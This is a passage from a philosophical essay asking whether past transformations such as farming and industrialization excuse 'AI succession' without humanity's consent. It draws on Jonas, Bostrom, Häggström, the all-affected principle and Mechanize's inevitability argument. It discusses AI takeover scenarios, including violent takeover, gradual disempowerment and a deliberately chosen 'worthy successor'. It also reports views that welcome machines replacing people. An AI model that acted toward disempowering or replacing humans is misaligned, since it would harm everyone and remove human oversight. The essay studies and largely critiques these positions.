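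In a violent takeover, AI systems would make the final decision to attack, but their developers would already have decided to take that risk. People could refuse only by stopping development beforehand or winning the fight. The deaths would be irreversible, and there might be no survivors to judge the result.

If people deliberately handed the world to a worthy successor, a few companies or governments might make the decision. Everyone else could refuse only if those in charge asked them and accepted the answer. People could reverse the decision only while they still had enough power to retake control, or if the successor agreed to return it. Whether any humans were left to judge the decision would depend on what the successor did.

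Gradual disempowerment, like farming, would be a change that no one chose. Each person could turn down a particular AI service, but not the economy and government that other people's choices produced. Voters could correct the change while they still had property and political influence, but would find it much harder after losing them. Most people might be alive to judge the result, though they might rely on AI systems for much of what they knew about it. If the change led to extinction through voluntary childlessness, each person could opt out by having children, but eventually no one would remain to judge it.

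People could decide for themselves whether to copy their minds onto computers or augment their brains. Those who declined might find it hard to earn a living among people who had become far more capable. Someone who kept their original body might be able to go back. The copies could judge the result, if they counted as the same people.

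## Whether the change could be undone, and how many it reaches

Many people would say that AI succession differs from earlier transformations because no one could undo it. A successionist can answer that no one can undo farming either. Foraging could feed only a small fraction of the eight billion people now alive, so most would starve if everyone went back to it. The world could not return to the economy of 1750 for much the same reason. If farming and industry were acceptable despite being permanent, permanence doesn't seem to be what makes AI succession wrong.

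This answer depends on what it means to undo a change. A family that sells its house and emigrates may never get the house back, but if the new city disappoints them, they can still find other jobs or move again. If a swindler takes their savings and passports, they may know exactly what has gone wrong and be unable to fix it.

### Going back, correcting the result, and staying able to correct it

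An "irreversible" change can therefore be one that rules out a return to the old way of life, one whose faults people can't correct, or one that leaves nobody with the power to correct anything. The cases differ a good deal on these points:

| Change | Can people go back? | Can people correct the result? | Does anyone stay able to correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Only early on | Yes, over thousands of years | Yes, but not the displaced foragers |
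| Industrialization | Only early on | Largely, but not most of the carbon dioxide | Yes |
| The internet | Not without great damage | Partly, within years | Yes |
| A new human generation | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Trinity test, had the air ignited | No | No | No |
| Mirror bacteria, if they spread | Probably not | Uncertain | Not in the worst case |
| Gradual disempowerment | Only early on | Only while people keep enough power | Fewer and fewer people |
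| Human extinction through AI | No | No | At most the AI systems |

Farming and industry are irreversible mainly in the sense that people can't return to the old way of life, but people did correct many of the results, as British workers did when they won factory laws and the vote. These precedents suggest that a change can be acceptable when people can't go back, but they don't show that it can be acceptable when people can't correct the results, because humanity as a whole never lost that ability. Some of the foragers whom farmers displaced did lose it, and few people now defend what happened to them.

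This is also why reversibility bears on consent. People who had no say in a change can still decide whether it stands if they are able to alter it later. If no one can alter the result, people can refuse only before the change happens.

A successionist might reply that the AI systems could still correct mistakes after succession, such as by reforming an unfair court or cleaning up a polluted river. But they would have no reason to correct the replacement of humanity unless they considered it a mistake. Assadi also mentions an extreme possibility, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that digital minds might gradually lose conscious experience if it didn't help them compete. Then no one could suffer from a mistake or regret it.

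Earlier changes were also easier to correct because nothing stayed fixed for long. Industry transformed the societies that farming had created, and each generation dropped some of its parents' values. Assadi thinks AI could end this turnover. AI systems need not age or die, they could store exact copies of their goals, and someone could reset them to an earlier version if those goals drifted. A civilization run by such systems might keep the same aims indefinitely. Assadi presents this as one way humanity might choose its future, since people could decide the aims, but a badly chosen aim would be just as lasting.

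Makrehchi takes a more hopeful view of history, arguing that people eventually used new rules and institutions to control upheavals from the invention of writing to nuclear weapons. He still thinks AI carries some risk of a catastrophe unlike any of them. His examples are also less reassuring than they seem, because they could only include upheavals that people survived to record.

### The value of waiting to find out

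Suppose a government is deciding whether to dam a wild valley. It can't get the valley back once it builds the dam, but if it waits, it can still build next year, when it will know more about how much people need the electricity and how much they value the valley. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analyzed choices like this and found that the chance to learn adds to the value of waiting.

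Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument. Analysts had often replaced each uncertain future benefit with its average and then picked the better option, and he admits to having done this himself. If P is the future benefit of preserving the valley and D is the future benefit of developing it, this method leaves out

option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

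where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. E[max(P, D)] is what the government gets on average if it learns the truth before choosing, and max(E[P], E[D]) is what it gets if it has to choose without learning. Option value is never negative, because a government can always ignore what it has learned. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

The same reasoning applies to other large changes. Suppose a change has a 70% chance of being worth 100 and a 30% chance of being worth −100, and no one can reverse it. People can act now, or they can wait until they know which it is, at the cost of a tenth of the gain:

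- Acting now gives 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40.
- Waiting gives 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 0 = 63, because people who learn that the change is bad will not make it.

People who wait give up 7 on average but avoid an average loss of 30. Waiting would be better unless it reduced the gain by more than about 43%.

Now suppose people can undo a bad result and lose only 20. Acting now gives 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, so waiting is no longer the better choice. The first farmers were in roughly this position, since a family that tried barley could give it up the next year. People who handed power to AI might never get it back, so they would have more reason to learn more before acting, even if the odds of a good result were the same.

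These illustrative numbers assume several things that may not be true of AI, including that people learn by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning," because the information arrives whether or not anyone acts. If people could find out only by making the change, waiting would give 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 100 = 33, which is worse than acting now. People can learn a good deal about AI from tests and from giving systems limited tasks, but no test can show what a world run by AI would be like after a century.

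The example also assumes that the decision maker can postpone the project, and Fisher points out that the information has value only in that case. A company that holds back an AI system does little for anyone's safety if a rival releases a similar one the next month. A band of foragers that put off farming had the same problem if its neighbors had already started.

Finally, the example adds everyone's gains and losses together. But other people's gains did not compensate a forager who lost his land and his life to farmers. In this kind of sum, human extinction also counts as an ordinary loss, which a large enough gain could outweigh.

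### Jonas's rule against staking humanity

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought no gain could justify such a gamble. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of his book *The Imperative of Responsibility* in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his rule that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never become "a stake in the hazards of action." In the example above, Jonas would reject acting now if the bad result were human extinction, even if the good result were worth a million instead of 100.

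Jonas believed that modern technology required a new rule. In his essay *Technology and Responsibility*, he wrote that all earlier ethics had taken the human condition as fixed. A medieval farmer could cheat or kill a neighbor, but could not end or redesign the species. Now people's power to change the world grows faster than their ability to foresee the results. Jonas therefore advised them to imagine the worst consequences vividly enough to be afraid, and to give these fears more weight than their hopes.

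His positive version of the rule is to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life," as *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas' works* (2004) quotes it. The word "genuine" matters because people might survive under AI rule, lose their dignity, and not mind. Jonas did not think their contentment would excuse anyone, because earlier generations could have shaped their wishes. He wrote that "the absence of protest would then itself be the gravest accusation." This is a serious challenge to anyone who counts on people who grow up after AI succession to endorse it.

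Jonas's objection to gambling with humanity doesn't depend on consent. By his rule, people may not risk human extinction even if everyone alive votes for it. A critic who follows him can therefore accept the whole precedent argument and still object to replacing humanity with AI. Farming and industrialization lacked consent, but the people who started them were not gambling with humanity's survival, or at least had no reason to think they were.

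The rule has two difficulties. Theis (2019), in *The Ethics of Responsibility*, explains that Jonas rested it on a metaphysical account of why human beings ought to exist. Jonas thought that living things, by striving to stay alive, show that existence is better than nonexistence. Many philosophers would agree that a deer tries to survive but deny that this creates a duty for anyone. A successionist could add that an AI might strive to continue too.

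The other difficulty is that almost any action carries some tiny risk to humanity. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström points out that even crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. A wrong turn by a driver in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. People who took Jonas literally could hardly leave the house, so anyone who applies his view needs a threshold below which they ignore a risk.

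Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% risk of human extinction from AI, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström considers current risks far too high and warns against applying such a figure to each new AI model. If every release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

### What delay costs people now alive

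Waiting can cause permanent losses too. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, notes in its guidance on option value that both the costs and the benefits of a policy may be irreversible. If advanced AI could cure cancer, a patient who died during a ten-year pause would never get the cure.

Bostrom, who is best known for warning about the dangers of AI, works out this argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging.

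In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If they kept the low death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, they would have about 1,400. Suppose launching superintelligence now has a chance x of killing everyone. It still lengthens the average life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years instead, x would have to be below one-third.

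This model leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer, so Bostrom adds it in a second model. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch in the second model is after about nine years, when the risk is still about 19%. Another year of safety work would cut the risk by nearly two percentage points, but the deaths from other causes during that year would outweigh the benefit.

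In more detailed versions, Bostrom assumes that researchers can make a system safer much faster once they have it, so much of the learning comes from building the system rather than waiting to build it. He suggests building it quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely. But the pause also has option value, because researchers can still hold the system back if it fails their tests. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

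He also warns that a pause might be hard to reverse. A short moratorium could become a permanent ban, or the body enforcing it could grow into a worldwide tyranny. But if doctors found another way to slow aging, fewer people would die during a pause, and a much longer one could be worthwhile.

People's interests conflict in ways the averages don't show. An 85-year-old woman with a failing heart may have little to lose from an early launch, while her ten-year-old great-grandson might have seventy good years ahead without it. Bostrom says the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier date than healthy, comfortable people, other things being equal. If policy gave extra weight to the worst off, that would usually be another reason to hurry.

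The models leave out people who have not been born. In earlier work, Bostrom showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if those people counted and the delay made extinction less likely. Häggström cites Bostrom's cautious estimate that 10 quadrillion people could still live on Earth. If extinction prevented all those lives, a one-in-a-million chance of it would mean an average loss of 10 billion lives. Bostrom told LessWrong readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people, which he sees as one part of a more complex view.

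Häggström replied to Bostrom's paper in a newsletter post, *Full speed ahead!* He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. This is a good objection to the comparison with surgery, because a patient can refuse an operation even if the average patient would benefit from it.

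The cost of delay is still a serious reason to develop AI, especially for anyone who expects to die soon. But it supports taking a risk for the sake of living people, as Barnett proposes, rather than replacing them. In Bostrom's hopeful scenario, people alive today survive the development of AI and live for centuries. A worthy successor that left no humans alive would not help the 170,000 people who die each day.

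### Share of humanity, speed, and room to stay out

Farming eventually reached nearly everyone, so AI succession could not affect a much larger share of humanity. It would affect far more people at once, since probably only several million people were alive when farming began. But a change can affect many people without requiring their consent. When the US central bank raises interest rates, it affects borrowers all over the world, and hardly anyone thinks it needs their permission. Consent can also be necessary when few people are affected. If invaders take an island from 500 people, they wrong each islander just as much as they would if 5 million lived there.

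Speed is a clearer difference. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and industry changed Britain over several generations. The internet reached three-quarters of humanity in a few decades. Makrehchi expects AI to spread more easily than nuclear technology, because a nuclear weapon requires rare materials, while anyone can copy an AI model once its developer has released it. He suggests watching whether schools, labor markets and laws adapt within years, or whether AI overwhelms them within months.

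People have less time to correct a fast change. After the first Luddite protests, a British knitter might have waited more than fifty years for the right to vote. If AI took over most work in ten years, people in his position would have to organize much faster, and they might lose their bargaining power before they succeeded.

Slow changes also leave people more room to stay out of them. The foragers of Denmark lived near farmers for a thousand years without taking up farming, and a few small groups elsewhere still live mainly by foraging. People who stay out can also help everyone else learn about a change before it finishes, because others can compare the two ways of life. If AI transformed every country at once, no one would be left living the old way for comparison.

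A country that rejected advanced AI might preserve this option, but it would have to survive alongside countries that used AI. Assadi argues that communities could ignore competitive pressure if defense were much easier than attack. Otherwise, they would probably need a world government or strong international agreements. Without any of these, a country that refused AI could end up like foragers surrounded by farms. In the worst forms of AI takeover, even a well-defended country might be unable to stay out of it.

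### Whether everyone affected should have a say

Some political philosophers hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, a view called the all-affected principle. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray trace it to a maxim in the law code of the emperor Justinian, "what touches all similarly must be approved by all." They illustrate it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulfur into the sky, which improves the weather in some countries and brings worse storms to others. Even if every American approved, people in the countries with worse storms would seem to have a right to be heard.

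This principle seems to argue strongly against letting a few companies decide on AI succession, which would affect everyone. *The Right to AI* (2025) already applies it to ordinary AI systems, because they influence who gets a loan or a university place. But the principle covers far more than AI. The political scientist Robert Dahl liked it, but recalled a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in American elections.

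In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin argues that the principle should cover everyone a decision might affect. Suppose a council can build a road past either Ann's house or Ben's. If only the person whose house the road will pass may vote, the council can't know who that is until it has chosen the route. So both should vote, and so should anyone who might gain or lose from another use of the money. Goodin concludes that, ideally, nearly every person on Earth would have a vote on nearly every decision made anywhere.

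He accepts that this is impractical, and suggests that international law could at least compensate people for harm from decisions made elsewhere. In a later chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, he explains that it once made sense for people to vote only with their neighbors, because neighbors affected one another often and deeply, while people far away mostly did not. That is no longer true, since a company in California can change the lives of people in Nairobi.

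Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, objects that Goodin's version of the principle can't show who should vote on what, which is what people wanted it for, because it includes everyone in every vote. He also thinks a vote can include too many people. If a decision affects a thousand villagers and a million outsiders can also vote, the outsiders can overrule the villagers out of prejudice. This second objection has little force against a vote on AI succession, because that decision would affect everyone.

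The first objection is a bigger problem for critics of AI succession. If almost every decision should have a worldwide vote, then farming, British coal and the Telecommunications Act all lacked proper authorization, as do most laws today. A critic who relies only on the number of people affected can't explain why AI succession is worse. The successionist can reply that humanity has always lived with decisions that broke this rule.

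Häggström asks for less than Goodin does. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, but he wouldn't give every person a veto. He has to point to what people could lose to explain why building superintelligence needs that agreement and setting interest rates doesn't.

Some versions of the all-affected principle allow for this. Fung and Gray describe one in which people get more influence the more a decision affects them, as when parents have more say than other residents in how a local school is run. On this version, someone who might pay more for bread because of AI has some claim to be heard, but someone whom AI might kill has a much stronger one, whether she shares that danger with eight billion people or with the last few hundred foragers on a coast.

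## Whether anyone decided, foresaw the result or could have asked

A critic of the precedent argument might say that nobody decided on farming, while AI succession would be somebody's decision. Asking whether people consented makes sense for a dam, which someone decides to build, but not for a drought. If farming was like the drought and AI succession would be like the dam, the lack of consent to farming shows very little about AI succession.

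The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson pointed out in 1767 that nations often stumble upon arrangements that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design." For example, students who each take the shortest way to the library across a lawn will, within a year, wear a path that no one planned. Unchosen changes such as the spread of farming also came about through people who were pursuing other aims.

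The students did not design the track, but a gardener could have predicted it and put up a fence. So even if no one chooses AI succession, people might still be able to foresee and stop it.

### Decisions within unchosen changes

Earlier transformations included some deliberate decisions. No one designed industrialization as a whole, but Cyrus McCormick II used new machines to take power away from particular workers. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner describes how McCormick spent about $500,000 in the 1880s on molding machines for his Chicago reaper factory. The machines made worse castings than the old process and cost more to run, and the factory gave them up after three years. But unskilled men could operate them, which allowed McCormick to destroy the union of skilled molders.

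Winner's other examples are harder to classify. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests a row of tomatoes in one pass, and bred tougher tomatoes to survive it. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had gone. Winner thinks "unintended" is the wrong word for this, because the university's research had favored big farms for decades, though he knows of no one who claimed it was a plot.

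AI succession could resemble any of these cases. Faggella's worthy successor would be a deliberate replacement. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI, seemed to welcome something similar in an October 2026 post, reproduced in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026). He called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader." A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people, although he did not say what should happen to people afterwards.

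Gradual disempowerment would be more like farming, because no one would choose the combined result. A successionist can therefore reply that no one would be choosing replacement by AI either, so the critic's contrast between a drought and a dam fails. That is true of gradual disempowerment, but the contrast still holds when a developer intends the replacement.

### The stream and the ship's captain

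*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published by Barnett's company, is a longer argument that nobody is choosing. It compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, not to a ship's captain who can pick a destination. People can put barriers in the stream's way, but the water eventually reaches the valley floor.

Their first evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same idea separately. In 1886 an American and a Frenchman independently discovered the process that manufacturers still use to make aluminum. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Isolated societies also develop the same things. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they met people who had separately developed irrigation, street grids, currency and standing armies. Barnett and his co-founders infer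 that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which people will find once they have the means.

They then discuss technologies that people have held back. The United States could restrict nuclear power because it had coal and gas. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because they have no substitute, and several countries built them despite efforts to stop them. Britain once banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. They accept that human cloning seems to be an exception, but point out that it would take decades to give any country an advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

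They conclude that people can delay or regulate a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage but can't avoid adopting it, and that AI that merely helps workers will lose out to AI that replaces them. A cleaner with a robotic arm still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without any cleaners. In their view, the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. They would hasten it, mainly for the wealth and the medical cures.

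This argument is about work, and AI succession requires more than automating work. If machines did every job, people might still own the machines and write the laws. Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that people could keep that position, and the history of aluminum has no bearing on that question.

### Replies to Mechanize

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago compares this view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether to save or damn them. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that works for individual people, so people on both sides of the argument have businesses to promote.

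Drago begins with the Aztecs, who put wheels on children's toys but never used carts, although porters could have pushed them. The Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. Societies evidently don't always adopt the efficient solution, even when they know about it. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the Aztecs had no rivals with carts, and that their main claim is about technologies with overwhelming advantages. Drago thinks this makes the theory impossible to test, because whenever people did without a technology, the theory's supporters can say its advantage must have been too small.

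We can test it to some extent, though. Sweden gave up its atomic bomb project in the late 1960s, when its most likely enemy, the Soviet Union, had thousands of nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have them today. So a country can turn down even a very powerful weapon, at least if it expects others to protect it. But Sweden's decision didn't rid the world of nuclear weapons, and a single developer might be enough to bring about AI succession.

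Drago's best example of steering is solar power, which used to cost far more than coal. Governments and investors who were worried about the climate paid for it, and manufacturers learned to make panels cheaply as they made more of them. He wants people to do the same for AI that assists workers, so that it becomes competitive before AI that replaces them becomes dominant. Solar power shows that people can change the order in which technologies arrive, but the change took decades, and AI developers may not leave that much time.

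He also notes that few people can advance the most powerful AI systems. Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, and reportedly had to add another half a billion after the researcher turned it down. If a few hundred researchers refused to build superintelligence, they could delay it considerably, whereas an early farmer who refused to plant barley made almost no difference to farming. This makes AI development look more like a decision than farming did.

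The Mechanize essay ends by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable." Drago finds it odd to recruit people for something that will happen anyway, but someone can consistently want an inevitable thing to come sooner. Hastening it is still a choice, as Barnett and his co-founders say themselves, and people can object to that choice. *Water Above the Ocean*, another reply to Mechanize, agrees that technology largely determines what a society is like, but it compares the end of British rule in Canada and in India. Both countries were bound to become independent, but Canada did so slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands died and millions lost their homes. The reply tells people who speed up automation not to pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity."

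Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a man who builds AI at one of the big labs. He expects humanity to lose power permanently and would prefer that it didn't, but he thinks superintelligence is something "we cannot stop at this point." If most of the people who could stop it believe this, they won't try. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) accuses technology leaders of promoting the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can make it safe.

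### What it would take for humanity to choose

Assadi, who wrote about farming as a change driven by competition, doesn't think humanity must always change without choosing how. He describes three conditions, any one of which could let people choose their future.

The first is a world government, which could forbid practices that give an advantage but that hardly anyone wants. Countries might form one voluntarily, or one country might conquer the rest. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of the world's output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar leap could raise a country's share from 15% to 95%, and that country might then be able to impose its will on everyone else.

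Another is strong coordination without a world government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licenses and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. They enforced the rules themselves. Countries later made a comparable agreement to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Assadi suggests that AI could make such agreements easier, for instance if rivals jointly built machines to enforce a treaty, although each side would have to worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the design.

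The last condition is a strong advantage for defense. Until farmers had ships that could reach them, the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean could keep foraging whatever happened on the mainland.

Assadi turns this into a rough calculation. If humanity can't choose its future without at least one of these conditions, then

P(unchosen future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defense)

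where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed too, and that humanity has not already gone extinct or lost power to an uncontrolled AI. Someone who put the three figures at 80%, 60% and 70% would have to accept at least a 34% chance of an unchosen future. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might exist and fail to use its power. Assadi doesn't defend any particular numbers. He wants to show how confident a person has to be in one of the conditions to dismiss the danger.

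Jan Kulveit makes a related criticism of Mechanize. He grants that humanity is not very coordinated now, but says it has been getting more coordinated. He adds that a civilization able to act on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop. The past may therefore be a poor guide to how much people can choose.

A future can be chosen without the consent of most people. Assadi would say that humanity had chosen its future if "some group of humans" decided what goals to give the AI systems that ran the world. That group could be a dictator's inner circle. So proving that AI succession would be a decision does not show that it would be worse than an unchosen change. However, if a group made the decision without asking anyone else, it is at least clear who should have asked.

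### A worse outcome and less freedom to choose it

Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion that AI could turn out much worse by our values than farming did by the values of foragers. Human biology pushes people toward certain values, and AI systems need not have the same tendencies. But he treated this as a separate question from whether people now have less freedom to choose the outcome than foragers had.

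People who warn that humanity will "lose control" of the future often fail to distinguish the two. Foragers had hardly any control over whether farming would spread, so they had little of it to lose. Garfinkel thinks that, to a significant degree, values changed because technology and the economy had changed first. He doesn't think farming spread because people came to approve of slavery or settled life. He guesses that without the technological and economic changes, the average society of AD 1000 would have been less than half as different from that of 10,000 BC as it was.

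The distinction limits what a successionist can argue from history. If no generation has ever controlled the long-run future, lacking that control is nothing new, but the results could still be far worse this time. A man who has been driven blindfolded all his life, and has always arrived somewhere pleasant, has as little control as ever on the day the car heads for a cliff, but much more reason to want it.

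The distinction also weakens some critics' arguments. If AI succession would be terrible, that is a good reason to prevent it, but it doesn't show that people had more say in the shift to farming than they have in AI succession.

### Whether anyone can foresee the result

The first farmers are easier to excuse than AI developers if they could not have known what they were starting. *On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay on how far people can steer history, argues that early humans in general could not have known this. They did not know how large the world was, and they made cheese long before anyone knew about bacteria. The essay adds that people today still understand the long-run effects of their actions poorly, but are no longer completely blind to them.

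The economist Tyler Cowen thinks we can predict the future hardly any better than people in the past could. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he writes that when printing and fossil fuels were new, no one had much idea what changes they would bring. Printing made modern science possible and also spread the works of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen would still choose it "in a heartbeat." He recommends "radical agnosticism" about predictions that AI will destroy humanity, since every detailed story about the future is unlikely. He supports research to make AI safer and has funded some of it, but he thinks people "should take the plunge." In his view, the stable decades that most Americans grew up in are ending anyway, so no one can choose to stay in them.

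The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen wrongly infers "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen." If astronomers spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth, no one could predict what the aliens would do, but no one should find that comforting. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance wouldn't help either, because anyone could then lower the estimated danger by listing more.

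Alexander considers whether the past gives a better estimate of the risk. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began, and none has killed everyone, which suggests that the risk of a new one doing so is close to zero. But he says one could also count the dozen or so times that a human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one. By his count, the newer species wiped out the older one every time, which suggests a risk close to 100%. The second figure is doubtful, since several early human species lived alongside their successors for a long time and no one is sure why they disappeared. But Alexander uses it only to show that the estimate depends on which list a person chooses, and that Cowen has given no reason to prefer his own.

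The precedent argument has the same weakness. Anyone who groups AI succession with farming and industry has already assumed that it belongs with them, which is the point in question.

Cowen is probably right that no one can describe the world of 2100 in any detail. This makes fully informed consent to AI impossible, but consent is still worth seeking. Not knowing what a new drug will do is hardly a reason to give it to people without telling them. Researchers tell the first volunteers that the effects are unknown, and then ask whether they will take it.

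### Whether foresight creates a duty

Some people who build AI have made quite specific predictions about its effects, of a kind that no early farmer could have made about foragers. In an article Drago quotes, Barnett put the chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20 years, and two in three within 100. Barnett expects people to live on other income, but he also said no one should rule out their losing their wealth to expropriation or violent revolution.

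Foreseeing a possible harm changes what people owe each other. A driver who hits a child she could not have seen may have done nothing wrong, but a driver who sees children playing beside the road has to slow down, even though she can't be sure that any of them will run out. The first farmers, who couldn't foresee where farming would lead, were like the first driver, while AI developers who expect their work to take power away from people, or think it might kill them, are more like the second.

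It is less clear that AI developers have a duty to get consent. A baker who opens a shop across the street from another can foresee that her rival will lose customers, but she doesn't need his permission, as she would to take over his house. Foreseeing a harm seems to create a duty to ask only when no one has a right to inflict that harm without asking. If AI only competed with people for jobs, its developers could compare themselves to the baker, though an economy in which no one can earn a living goes well beyond ordinary competition. The comparison is much weaker if they expect AI to take people's lives or their say in government.

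An engineer who can't stop AI development alone can still warn people and refuse to work on the most dangerous projects, so her inability to stop it doesn't excuse her from this duty. The ranchers near the Trinity test would have benefited from a warning even if no one had been able to cancel the test.

Critics can use this to distinguish AI from the earliest farming, but not from every later transformation. Parliament could foresee that enclosure would take grazing away from some families, and it went ahead.

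### Whether anyone could have asked

Sigal Samuel argued in Vox that the old inventions are bad precedents for other reasons. Inventors introduced printing and the telegraph without public approval, but consulting a whole society would have been very hard before mass communications existed, and neither invention threatened to wipe out humanity or make it subservient to another species. Samuel says that when people created technologies with such dangers, they tried to set up some public control, as in the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons.

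Her point about communications excuses the first farmers completely, but industrial Britain much less, because workers there were already petitioning a Parliament that most of them could not vote for.

Today it is probably possible to ask people for their consent. More than 640 million people voted in India's 2024 election. A worldwide vote on AI would be much harder to organize, and some governments would not hold an honest one, but these obstacles are political. *When did the rest of us consent to AI?*, published in South Africa's Daily Maverick, calls for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity.

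People could be consulted in stages rather than through a single yes or no vote. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* describes one such plan by the political theorist Hélène Landemore. AI systems would first gather people's views and draft recommendations from them. People would then discuss the recommendations with each other, with AI facilitating, and citizens' assemblies in every country would take up the most important issues. California already runs an online platform for the middle stage, where people discuss how AI affects work. If the question were whether AI should replace humanity, though, people would need some way to check that the AI systems summarizing their views had not slanted them.

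It also matters what people are asked to approve. In the Ash Center's *AGI and Democracy* (2024), Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal think that before anyone discusses safety rules for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, the public should decide whether companies may pursue it at all. They warn that people who don't help shape this project now may not get a chance later.

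Samuel expects the objection that ordinary people know too little. She agrees that the public should not settle technical details, but she quotes Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, as saying that voters are the right people to ask about the direction they want society to take.

### A panel of 100 citizens

Greenblatt put a version of this idea to Barnett in June 2025. He imagined choosing 100 English speakers at random and giving them several months to read and question experts. They would then decide how much risk of violent disempowerment was worth accepting for faster AI progress, and whether speeding up AI worldwide was a good thing. He asked Barnett what he thought they would conclude, and whether he would change his mind if they strongly disagreed with him.

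Barnett doubted that such a panel would reveal much about what people want. He thought people reason differently about large policy questions than about their own lives, and he cared more about their preferences for their own lives. He also said a few months is too short for most people to master such a complex subject. He compared it to vaccine policy, which we trust people with doctorates to design, rather than people who have spent a few months reading about vaccines online.

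He nevertheless guessed that the panel would let AI development continue at about its present rate, perhaps slightly slower and with more rules on things like job losses and harm to children. He expected this because most policymakers and academics held that view and the panel would largely defer to them. If the panel called for a pause instead, he doubted he would change his mind, though he said that would depend on how the exercise worked.

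The comparison with vaccines only partly supports his argument. An immunologist knows better than a bus driver how often a vaccine causes a fever, but not whether the driver should accept a 5% risk of death in exchange for a chance at a much longer life. The panel's question requires both kinds of judgment, and experts have special authority over only the first. The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, dealt with a similar mix when they reviewed recombinant DNA research.

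Barnett has a stronger point about people's own lives. Someone might tell a panel that society should slow down, then go home and pay for the newest AI system to help with her mother's illness. Her purchase shows something about what she wants that her answer to the panel doesn't. But private choices can also hide what people want for everyone, as they did for the students who kept using TikTok while wishing it didn't exist.

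In his first reply, Barnett said that collective consent to something like farming is not practically achievable. The panel would be a small step toward achieving it, but he would probably not defer to it. He thinks costs and benefits should decide the matter even when asking is possible, so the difficulty of asking is only part of his reason for not relying on consent. His position is consistent, but farming can't support it, because nobody in the Stone Age turned down a chance to ask for consent.

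### Technologies as laws

According to most of the replies so far, the people behind earlier transformations had an excuse that AI developers lack. Winner's work suggests a different reply, that many of those people had no excuse either.

Winner compares new technologies to laws. A highway or a factory system settles how people will live and work for generations, and people have the most freedom to choose when it is first introduced. After that, money and habit make it hard to change. Winner therefore thinks new technologies deserve the same careful attention as political rules. According to *No innovation without representation*, an article on that slogan, he went further in a later essay and argued that groups likely to be affected should have representatives while people are still deciding what the technology will be. Such representation is closer to political authorization than to individual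 consent.

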